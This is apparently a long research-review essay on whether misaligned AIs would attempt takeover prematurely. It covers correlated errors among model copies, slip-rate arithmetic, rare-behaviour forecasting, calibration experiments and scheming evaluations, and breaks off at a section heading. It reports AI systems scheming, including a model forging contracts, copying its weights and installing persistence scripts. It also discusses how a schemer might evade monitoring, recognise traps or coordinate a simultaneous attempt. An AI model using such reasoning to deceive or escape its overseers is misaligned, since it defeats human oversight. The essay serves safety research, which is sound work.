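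How an AI fails depends on which skills it gains first. An AI that can deceive but can't judge its own odds will hide successfully for a while and then attack too soon, as in titotal's simulations. One that judges its odds well but deceives badly may never attack, because people catch it while it is waiting. This second failure is closer to the sordid stumble, although Hubinger expects developers to catch such a system in training and not release it. *There is no IQ for AI* makes a related criticism of what it calls the Warning Shots story, in which AI improves along a single scale that people can track, letting them respond to problems as they appear. titotal's post also allows for uneven ability, such as an AI that is superhuman at mathematics but no better at geopolitics than a foolish person.

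AIs will plausibly learn to assess their own abilities and situation early. Knowing that you can't beat a chess grandmaster is much easier than beating one, and an AI that understands its own situation would know that developers are watching it. But the odds of a takeover depend on things an AI can't easily observe, such as how its developers monitor it and how governments would react. An AI can learn to recognize that a takeover would fail long before it can tell a 40 percent chance of success from an 80 percent one, and it needs that finer judgement as its chances improve.

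### Small deceptions and failed takeovers

Shah gave several ways people might learn that AIs deceive them, only one of which requires an AI to misjudge its chances. An AI might be so incompetent that its bad behaviour mainly shows what better versions of it would do. It might try a deceptive plan and get caught. It might know that its plan will probably fail but try anyway, because a new system is about to replace it. Finally, a person or another AI might convincingly demonstrate its bad goals.

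Kokotajlo's argument is about an AI that tries a plan and gets caught, and he agreed that it hardly applies to an AI facing replacement or to a person proving the case.

Shah also asked why an AI would save its deception for a takeover when it could, for example, deceive a chief executive into handing over all the company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to get the money back, or at least shut the AI down, so the AI would have a reason to wait. He accepted that an AI might not wait if it could spend the money on a copy of itself in North Korea or on lobbying for legal rights, or if it had a short-term goal that it could achieve before anyone noticed.

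Shah replied that the same argument would wrongly imply that humans never deceive each other until they can take over the world. Kokotajlo thought people were a poor comparison because they are varied and power is spread among them, whereas AI systems will probably be less varied and power less spread out. Shah expected the opposite, because people seem to him more alike than AI systems will be. People grow up in fairly similar environments, while developers train AI systems for very different tasks.

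Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo had assumed that somebody would have to die or that millions of dollars would have to be lost. Hubinger's definition required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. Shah was willing to count laboratory evidence if it could create agreement among experts, and gave the example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game whose misbehaviour became a well-known illustration of a badly chosen reward. Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition, and said that if such minor cases count, having no warning shots at all probably would mean a sudden jump.

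Kokotajlo then suggested putting numbers on a range of warning shots. Shah gave these:

| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some real damage, mostly to reputation and trust | An assistant falsely claims it can't use a scheduling tool, because it prefers email | 95% |
| Comparable to things the law punishes | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| A lot of damage, and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
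| An AI tries to take over the world and fails | None | 20% |

Shah's figures are based on the assumptions that AI improves without a sudden jump, and that people have not solved the problem in practice by the time AIs capable of deliberately causing each level of damage do a significant amount of the world's work. Without the second assumption, the figures would be somewhat lower, because people might solve the problem first or it might never exist. He found his own examples somewhat implausible, and he gave 20 percent mostly because he was reluctant to rule something out. That figure excludes attempts that other AIs stop, because he thought people would already have lost control if that were happening.

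Shah's 20 percent and titotal's near-certainty that the first attack will be premature rest on different assumptions. titotal starts with a thousand AIs that have all decided to take over the world. Shah assumes only that the problem remains unsolved, so his figure also allows for futures in which few AIs want to take over, or in which they succeed. So someone could accept titotal's model in full and still think a failed takeover unlikely.

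The first visible attempt is therefore more likely to be a small deception than a failed takeover, and small deceptions are weaker evidence about calibration. An assistant that lies about a scheduling tool loses little if its user finds out, so it needs only a small chance of success to make the lie worthwhile. An AI that launches a takeover and fails loses everything, so bad judgement is a better explanation for its attempt, although it might still have been desperate or bold.

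Kokotajlo called an attempted takeover that fails a "strong" warning shot and the lesser kinds "weak" ones. He cared about the difference because he expected weak ones to increase caution only moderately, whereas a strong one would make a later takeover much easier to prevent. Shah thought weak ones could also make people much more careful if they weren't careful already. titotal is closer to Shah, and points to the decades of airport security that followed the September 11 attacks and to the effect of Chernobyl on nuclear power. But those disasters had many victims, so they are better evidence about Shah's 60 percent category than about an assistant that lies.

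### Safeguards and training

Developers can delay the first attempt without making it weaker, as the reply in the forum exchange about the winner's curse pointed out. That reply began with an AI that doesn't consider its odds and that grows more capable as its developers become less able to stop it.

Suppose the AI makes one attempt a year. An attempt that gets past the developers has a 10 percent chance of success in the first year, 20 percent in the second, and so on up to 100 percent in the tenth. If the developers block nothing, the first attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time. If they block half of all attempts, the first one to get through succeeds about 20 percent of the time. That chance rises to 45 percent if they block four in five, and to 65 percent if they block nine in ten.

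Blocking still helps developers by giving them time and evidence. Developers who block four in five attempts stop an average of four before one gets through, and those who block nine in ten stop an average of nine. If they recognise these attempts and publish them, the first attempt the public sees will be early and probably weak, even though the first to get past the developers is dangerous. If they treat each one as a software fault and fix it quietly, the public may see nothing until an attempt has a good chance of succeeding.

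A commenter on Peter McCluskey's 2023 post, *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, thought that training could also remove the kind of AI that attacks too soon. The commenter expected AIs to vary less in how they judge their odds of success than in how much they think they would lose if a rival took over. The commenter also thought that if an AI's mistaken picture of the world caused a catastrophe, that AI would more likely be doing alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the right goals, than trying to seize power.

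In titotal's basic simulation, this kind of selection would be very effective. Removing the most optimistic 1 percent of the thousand schemers in training would move the average first attack from 3.5 years to about 5.4, and removing the most optimistic 10 percent would move it to about 7.4. But this assumes that training can identify which systems are too optimistic about a takeover, and there is no realistic way to score that. McCluskey saw nothing that would make an early AGI well calibrated about new kinds of interaction with people, and another reader assumed by default that causal models, in people as well as in AIs, are less accurate when they are harder to test.

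In a separate forum debate, one participant argued that any AI intelligent enough to be frightening would notice after a few mistakes that it was overconfident, and adjust. The other replied that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, and that an AI might notice the fault but be unable to fix it without getting worse at other things. A commenter on *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, thought overconfidence would also make AIs less capable, because they would start plans that were disastrous for themselves. The commenter therefore expected the first misaligned AIs to fail partway through their takeover attempts, and expected more warning shots than traditional takeover stories imply.

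Rehearsing an attack only helps if the results are clear. titotal imagines two groups who each plan to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. One group correctly thinks it needs ten years of testing, while the other believes the hype and allows one year. Both run secret trials with ambiguous results. The first group concludes that the system needs far more work, while the second concludes that it is ready, attacks, and fails. A scheming AI that rehearses in secret could make the same mistake.

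## Copies of one model: how independent are their decisions?

Two copies of one AI model will probably draw the same conclusion from an ambiguous drone trial, whereas two groups of people can draw opposite conclusions because they think differently. The judgments of a million copies are therefore not independent. But the copies are not perfectly alike, and among millions of them even a rare difference can matter.

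### Why similar systems might wait together

Hubinger's case for similarity is mostly economic. He expects training the first advanced AI to cost so much more than running it that its developer will be able to run many copies as soon as training ends. He expects most other organisations to buy or license that system. Those that insist on training their own, such as a government wary of a rival state's AI, will use a training method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, so a misaligned first generation could pass its goals on. Less cautious developers may train something different once costs fall, but Hubinger expects their systems to be well behind the best ones by then.

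He infers that advanced AIs will all be about equally aligned. If the first one is a schemer and its developers miss this in training, the others will probably be schemers too, with similar goals. They could then wait for the best moment and act at the same time, leaving people no chance to recover. A schemer that expects its replacement to share its goals would also lose little by being replaced, so it would have one less reason to make an early, hopeless attempt.

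Shah agreed that advanced AIs would probably use similar algorithms, but he didn't think this meant they would have similar goals. Developers adapt a general model to different jobs by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of each job, and Shah thought alignment depended significantly on this step. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goals alone. The medical and coding versions of one model count as one schemer if Hubinger is right, but if Shah is right, they may judge their chances differently, and the attempt filter can select between them.

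Shah also doubted that similarity makes coordination easy. People are built alike and still fail to cooperate, and even identical systems can conflict if each cares about what happens to itself. If every copy wants to keep running, for example, a copy whose user plans to shut it down tonight has a reason to act tonight, while a copy with a year of work ahead has a reason to wait. Hubinger accepted that AIs might have such preferences, but expected copies to cooperate on them pretty effectively.

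Shah's main objection was that Hubinger's story requires the AIs, as a group, to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal, with no clumsy stage in between. Shah thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in one AI's abilities applied equally to a group. Of the possible sources of warning he had listed, he thought similarity between the AIs ruled out only exposure by another AI. Hubinger thought similarity also made a botched plan less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to mess up.

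Copies with similar goals would still need a way to coordinate a simultaneous attempt. Copies at different companies may be unable to communicate, so they would need to follow the same rule and react to the same public signal, such as a date or a news story. If each copy instead decides based on what it sees, their decisions will match only to the extent that they see the same things and make the same mistakes.

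### A formula for shared mistakes

It is possible to put a number on this by returning to titotal's thousand schemers and splitting the error in each one's guess into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

$$G_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i\right)$$

G is schemer i's guess, μ is the average guess and σ is the standard deviation of the guesses. S is the error all schemers share, and U is the schemer's own error. The errors are all independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when the schemers' guesses are independent, to 1, when they all make the same guess.

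The shared error moves every guess by the same amount and averages out to zero, so it has no effect on the expected date of the earliest guess. Only the schemers' own errors pull the guesses apart, and their spread is σ√(1−ρ). The expected earliest guess is therefore

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$$

where m is the average highest value among N independent draws from a standard bell curve. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* collects ways to compute it, and for a thousand draws it is about 3.24. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, had already shown more generally how to derive the averages of ordered, equally correlated values from those of uncorrelated ones.

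The formula explains why a correlation of 0.9 moves the expected first attack from about 3.5 years to about eight. The square root of 1 − 0.9 is 0.316, so the first attack comes 2 × 0.316 × 3.24, or about two years, before the average guess of ten years. The table gives the expected time of the first attack, in years, for other correlations and for a million schemers.

| Correlation | 1,000 schemers | 1,000,000 schemers |
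|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Among a million schemers with a correlation of 0.9, the first attack comes at about the same time as it would among ten independent ones. Raising the correlation to 0.95, which halves the variance they don't share, would delay the first attack by about another 0.9 years.

The more correlated the copies' errors are, the more the first attacker has in common with the rest. If the errors are independent, the first of a thousand schemers attacks about 6.5 years before the average schemer plans to. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is only about two years, whatever the date of the first attack. If that attack came at year five, the average copy would probably be planning its own for about year seven, which is still three years too early. The first attacker would be the most overconfident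 copy, but all the copies would share most of its mistake.

An important weakness of the formula is that it describes typical copies and assumes that their errors follow a bell curve. As with the ten poor guessers among 990 accurate ones, a few exceptions can determine when the first attempt happens. Even if the other copies agree closely, it is enough for one in a million to read a garbled document and decide to attack now. Whether Hubinger's copies all wait therefore depends more on the behavior of the most unusual copy than on how similar most of them are.

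### One slip in a million

Copies of a model behave differently partly because they sample their outputs at random. A developer could remove this variation by always taking the model's most likely next word. Variation in deployment context would be much harder to remove, because the ability to work with different tasks, tools and documents is what makes a model useful. Agents running at the same time can also respond differently to the same opportunity, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which only some of them joined.

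A schemer that means to lie low has to do so in every run. If it slips with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one slip in N runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

If runs are independent and the schemer slips in one run in a million, the chance of at least one slip is 63 percent after a million runs and 95 percent after three million. For a slip rate of p, it takes about 3/p runs to reach 95 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion runs a day, a slip rate of one in a million would mean a thousand slips a day. To have a 95 percent chance of no slips in a billion runs, the schemer would have to slip less than once in about 20 billion runs.

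This arithmetic is a strong reason to doubt that a model used by millions of people could keep a secret indefinitely. But it includes slips that nobody notices. If people recognise only one slip in a thousand, a model that slips once in a million runs would need three billion runs, rather than three million, for a 95 percent chance of a recognised slip.

Not every run gives a schemer a real chance to make a mistake. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might decide once to do well in training and store that decision, but might have to ask repeatedly whether now is the time to escape. He compares the question of when to escape to deciding whether to start a coup in a police state where the police watch everyone, try to trick people into crimes, and control much of what they hear. The schemer could get the answer wrong each time it asks. If it asks rarely, it makes fewer mistakes but may miss its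 chance, and people have longer to make their AI systems safe. If it spends too much effort on the question, it does worse at its assigned task, and training will penalize it.

A schemer can also lower its slip rate by doing less in secret. Carlsmith gives the example of a spy in the Manhattan Project, who could pretend to be loyal more easily than get away with sabotage, because a spy who only pretends can behave exactly like a loyal employee. Similarly, a schemer that behaves well until an obvious opportunity appears has very little to hide day to day, while one that inserts flaws into code or underperforms on safety research has to avoid detection each time. Early slips should therefore come disproportionately from models that are already undermining their developers, which may not be the models most likely to try to escape.

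Ordinary testing can't measure rates this low. If a model passes a thousand tests without a slip, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its slip rate is below about 0.3 percent. A model slipping at just under that rate would do so nearly three million times in a billion runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 20 billion would take 60 billion clean tests.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

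Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, looked for a way around this problem. Their method uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour in response to it. One response can't reveal this probability, but researchers can estimate it by sampling hundreds of responses to the same query or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to certain words. They may then find that a query that looks safe produces the behaviour 1 percent of the time.

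Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To predict how high those will be in a larger set of queries, the researchers converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

According to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should often fall roughly in a straight line when ψ is high. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Under this fit, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

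Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 0.2 percent of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the worst of a million about 6.5 percent, even though none of the original 100 would have seemed worrying.

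In their first experiment, the researchers generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72 percent were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. They found that harmful output could be likely across a whole deployment even when no single query regularly produced it.

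Their second experiment is closer to scheming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model to adapt it to a job. The prompts covered fields such as sales and medicine and gave the model various personalities. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions that offered an ordinary action and a misaligned one, such as gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights elsewhere.

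The researchers then took small samples in which no system prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, and predicted how often prompts in the larger set would. Their method was off by a factor of about 11 on average, and the simpler method by a factor of more than 12,000. Their method also better predicted the highest probability of a misaligned answer to a single question, but the two methods did about equally well when the researchers scored each prompt on ten questions at once.

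A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 11 is still more useful than assuming that what never happened in testing will never happen. But the test was artificial, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended tasks. Because the method uses only ten values, an unusual sample can skew the forecast. The researchers also checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, since generating billions of queries would have cost too much. And they assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but users may find new uses for a model, and attackers may change their approach.

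*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient estimate of each query's risk with the same kind of extrapolation. Its experiment used 309 queries, each paraphrased 25 ways. Risks estimated from 30 percent of the queries reliably predicted the chance that the worst of the rest would exceed a given level of harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims for a precise probability of a specific rare event, and regards the forecasting method as better suited to anticipating when failures will emerge at scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is among realistic prompts, loses resolution as the behaviour becomes rarer.

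For scheming, the method's weakest assumption is that tests resemble deployment. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would have low elicitation probabilities in the sample, so a line fitted to them would produce a forecast that is too low. The method also needs risk to rise smoothly from the ordinary queries to the worst ones. If a schemer waits for one specific event, such as getting access to its own weights, and that event never occurs in testing, there may be no gradual rise to extrapolate. Such forecasts are therefore more likely to anticipate a careless schemer's slips than a patient schemer's planned attempt.

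### Telling a disposition from an odd context

After a slip, investigators will want to know whether it reflects how the model behaves in general or only how it behaves in a strange situation. Consider two hypothetical models that each slip once in a million runs on average. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping in every context, while Model B always slips in one context in a million and never in the others. Over three million runs in varied contexts, each model has a 95 percent chance of slipping at least once, and the first incident could look the same for both.

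| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip in an ordinary context | One in a million | Zero |
| Chance of a slip in the incident's context | One in a million | 100% |
| Chance of a slip somewhere in three million runs | 95% | 95% |
| Expected slips if investigators rerun the incident's context 1,000 times | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Any copy of model A could have produced the incident, so it is evidence about the model as a whole. But it may not be evidence of scheming, because a schemer that hides almost perfectly and a harmless model that occasionally malfunctions could produce such incidents at the same rate. Comparing several incidents would help, because malfunctions should be unrelated to each other, while a schemer's slips should tend to serve the same goal, for instance by repeatedly trying to send the weights to outside servers.

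How much we can infer about other copies from model B's slip depends on what was unusual about the context. If a user had told the model to play a murderous computer from a novel, the slip is weak evidence about copies in ordinary use. If instead the context suggested that nobody was monitoring the model and that it could copy its own weights, that was the kind of opportunity a schemer would wait for, and the other copies may never have had it.

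Investigators can separate these cases by changing one detail at a time. If the slip goes away when they remove the fictional role, the role was probably responsible. If it goes away only when they tell the model that people are watching, its good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence of good intentions. Trying a range of situations also helps. Jones and colleagues scored each system prompt on ten questions, and one of their measures was the lowest of the ten probabilities of a misaligned answer. If the lowest probability is high, the prompt has changed the model's behaviour broadly. If only one of the ten is high, the prompt may have changed only the answer to that question.

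Many real cases will probably fall between models A and B. An AI system might misbehave 5 percent of the time in the incident's context, 1 percent of the time in similar ones, and once in ten thousand runs in ordinary use. A gradual decline like that suggests a tendency that all copies share and some contexts strengthen, while a rate that drops straight to zero when investigators change one irrelevant phrase suggests an odd trigger.

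These checks assume that the model treats the investigation like the original incident. A schemer has a strong reason to behave well if it suspects that the investigators staged the scene, and Carlsmith expects developers to try to trap schemers with apparent opportunities to misbehave. A slip that recurs in the reconstruction is therefore good evidence of a stable tendency, but one that doesn't recur could mean either that the original context was unusual or that the model recognised the test.

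## Experiments on self-assessment and consistency in language models

The attempt filter works only if AI systems differ in how well they judge their own odds of success, and it will matter for advanced systems only if poor judgement persists as capability grows. Researchers can't score an AI's forecast of whether its takeover attempt would succeed, so most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where they can use automatic tests to check its forecast of whether it will fix a bug.

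Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The models predicted this well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task, and an escape would be a new kind of task for most systems.

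### Forecasts of success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem, then tried to solve it in a separate session. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake, yet every model overestimated its success rate.

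Most models could still tell, to some extent, which problems they would solve. More often than chance, they gave a higher estimate to a problem they solved than to one they failed. A schemer with this mix of skills would be too optimistic about all its opportunities but would tend to choose one of the better ones.

Overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. If that difference lasted, some developers' models would get better at judging their chances of success while others would get better only at the tasks, and the first scheming attempt would more likely come from the second group.

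In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were current at the start of 2026 on 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. These problems were harder, requiring changes to 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the repair and another copy estimated the chance of success, so the experiment measured how well a model judges another copy's work.

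| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Three quarters through | On seeing the finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

After seeing the finished repair, the models overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini solved the fewest tasks and gave the highest estimates, averaging 99 percent before any work began. If these had been escape attempts, the boldest system would also have been the least capable, as titotal expects, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

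The estimates also changed widely within a single model. Claude's average fell from 58 percent to 17 midway, below its real success rate, and returned to 61 when a copy saw the finished repair. The drop was almost useless for predicting success, because it was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's was slightly larger in the successful ones. A schemer with estimates like these might go ahead or hold back depending on when it assessed its chances.

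The prompt's wording also affected the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the assessing copy to look for bugs instead of asking whether the repair was correct, its estimates fell by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's fell further for bad repairs, although with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. Two copies of a model could therefore judge the same plan differently because only one was told to be critical.

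Models from different companies made similar mistakes. In 87 percent of cases, all three made the same prediction before work began about whether a repair would succeed, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. This agreement differs from the correlated errors of titotal's thousand schemers, which were as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If every schemer is too optimistic, they all make their attempts earlier, and the first one to fail is less unusual.

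### Betting on inflated odds

A model could state inflated odds of success without relying on them. To check whether models act on their stated odds, Barkan and colleagues offered each one nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for a correct program and charging a dollar for a wrong one. They arranged the contracts so that a model could do half of them. Accepting all of them, or none, would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

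The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out and were prompted to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight contracts, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time.

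The models chose sensibly given their beliefs, each accepting a contract when its estimate passed a fairly consistent threshold, roughly as a risk-averse agent maximising expected value would. The attempt filter assumes a similar process, in which a sensible rule leads to a bad decision because the estimate is too high. Risk aversion would delay an attempt, but most models became less risk-averse after losing more than two dollars. This weakly resembles a schemer with little to lose, though losing three dollars in a coding game is very different from facing deletion.

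In a third experiment, models estimated their chances of success after every step of a software repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Developers may be able to train away poor calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and rewarded it at each step for stating a confidence that matched how the task turned out. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling successful from unsuccessful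 attempts at the same task.

This is good evidence that overconfidence is not a permanent feature of language models. Users want to know when they can trust an agent, so developers have a commercial reason to fix overconfidence. But the training relied on many attempts with known outcomes, and developers have no such data for real escapes. A system could therefore learn to judge its own code very well and still misjudge its chances against a security team.

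### Shared errors and scattered ones

If one copy of a model badly overrates a plan, the other copies may or may not share its mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a version of this difference by giving models the same questions at least 30 times each. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

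$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

"Error-incoherence" is the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

Incoherence corresponds to 1 − ρ in the formula for copies' shared mistakes, so the more incoherent a model's errors are, the earlier the first copy would act compared with the average copy. Hägele and colleagues measured answers and code, not forecasts, so their numbers cannot go directly into the formula, but the direction of their results is relevant.

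Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains only part of this, because among runs on the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

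Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but scatter accounted for a larger share of those errors, because the networks learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

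An escape would be long and difficult, so copies of one model might well differ in how they would carry it out, or whether they would try, even though they have the same weights. The attempt filter would then have more variation to select from. The same inconsistency makes a copy that starts an escape less likely to follow a plan to the end. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues the wrong goal. If they are right, the first alarming incident may look like clumsy scheming with no stable goal behind it.

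A schemer could reduce the scatter in its decisions by considering each one several times and combining the answers. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging would help a schemer decide when to act, but not once it had started, since it usually can't undo a step in the real world.

The method needs a known right answer, so the researchers could not apply it fully to open-ended goals. It would also miss a schemer that gives good answers while it waits, because there would be no errors to analyse. The researchers warn that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, systematic error could dominate as the model improves.

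### Scheming rates in controlled tests

Researchers can also put a model in an invented situation where scheming would help it achieve its goals and count how often it schemes. In one set of tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, a model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers want something different. It may be able to disable their oversight or copy its own weights over those of its replacement.

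Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) repeated these tests, first published in December 2024, on newer models. More capable models schemed more often on average, but some schemed significantly less than their predecessors on one task and significantly more on another. A ranking of models by their tendency to scheme would therefore depend on the tests used.

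Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the version Anthropic released. The released version schemed about half as often when the prompt gave it no goal, or gave it a goal without urging it to pursue that goal at any cost. When the prompt did urge it to do so, the two versions' rates of scheming did not differ significantly.

In the most extreme run, the early version was supposed to protect an animal-welfare policy. It forged a binding contract with signatures from regulators, drafted a press release, and wrote programs to restore its changes if anyone removed them. It also saved copies of what it took to be its own weights under names such as "emergency_ethical_override". Apollo Research judged that the plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting, partly because the model had set up a scheduled task incorrectly. An elaborate, conspicuous plan that probably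 wouldn't have worked is close to what the two filters predict, but it came from one of the most capable models of its time, and Apollo had not seen weaker models try anything like it.

The tests only partly show whether more capable models hide their scheming better, because researchers can count only the scheming they recognise. Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more thoroughly and proactively and often left notes for their successors, though a file openly named as an override isn't well hidden.

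In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the causes of scheming one at a time. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as auditing a bank's security, and a short task that it should be able to complete honestly. They then added a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, or hints about how to pursue the goal.

Without any of these additions to the prompt, the five models schemed in 22 to 32 percent of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rate to 81 percent for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, 79 percent for the larger Qwen3-32B, 76 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 percent for OpenAI's o1. The prompt therefore mattered far more than the model until the researchers added detailed hints. With those hints, o1 schemed in 98 percent of runs and Claude in only 69 percent.

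The rates are much too high to be estimates of everyday behaviour. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given both a goal and a hint. They used another language model to classify runs as scheming or not, and human reviewers disagreed with about one in six of its positive verdicts. The reported figures also imply that this classifier gave a positive verdict on every run in the review sample, so the review can't show how well it recognises runs without scheming. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

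A rate across scenarios also doesn't show how often a behavior recurs when the same scenario is repeated, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a tendency that all copies share from a reaction to particular contexts. To do that, they would have to run each scenario many times, as Hägele and colleagues did with their questions.

### Models that recognise the test

Any of these rates can be too low if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Apollo Research found that under 1 percent of runs contained written reasoning in which a model realised it was in a test and acted on that. In later work with Apollo on training models not to scheme, OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run.

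Suppose a model schemes in 10 percent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and never schemes in the rest. If it recognises 2 percent of tests at random, researchers will measure a scheming rate of 9.8 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, they will measure 7.9 percent, and may think the model has improved by a fifth when its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. The distortion could be much worse, because recognition probably isn't random. A test with an unguarded server and a convenient motive offers the best opportunity to scheme and is also the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised exactly the runs in which it would otherwise have schemed, the measured rate would be zero.

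Awareness of being tested doesn't always reduce scheming. In one of Apollo's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that something appeared to be a test but that it would continue with its original purpose anyway. A model might even scheme more because it treats the test as a game. These counts would miss any awareness that a model does not write down. Ruan and colleagues saw no sign of test awareness in the reasoning they read but could not rule it out.

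A schemer that can tell a trap from a real opportunity will pass, so the ones researchers catch in the laboratory will tend to be those that can't. Apollo has had to correct implausible dates and file sizes in its scenarios because newer models checked them. *AutoHoney* describes a pipeline that plants opportunities to scheme in real production codebases, where a model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

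Falling rates of visible misbehaviour are hard to interpret. In July 2026, Apollo Research noted that these rates were dropping in the most advanced models, and asked whether the models were becoming better behaved or just better at doing what they believe the grader rewards. It also reported that the reinforcement learning developers use, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes models more inclined to seek reward.

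### The lesson of the ape language experiments

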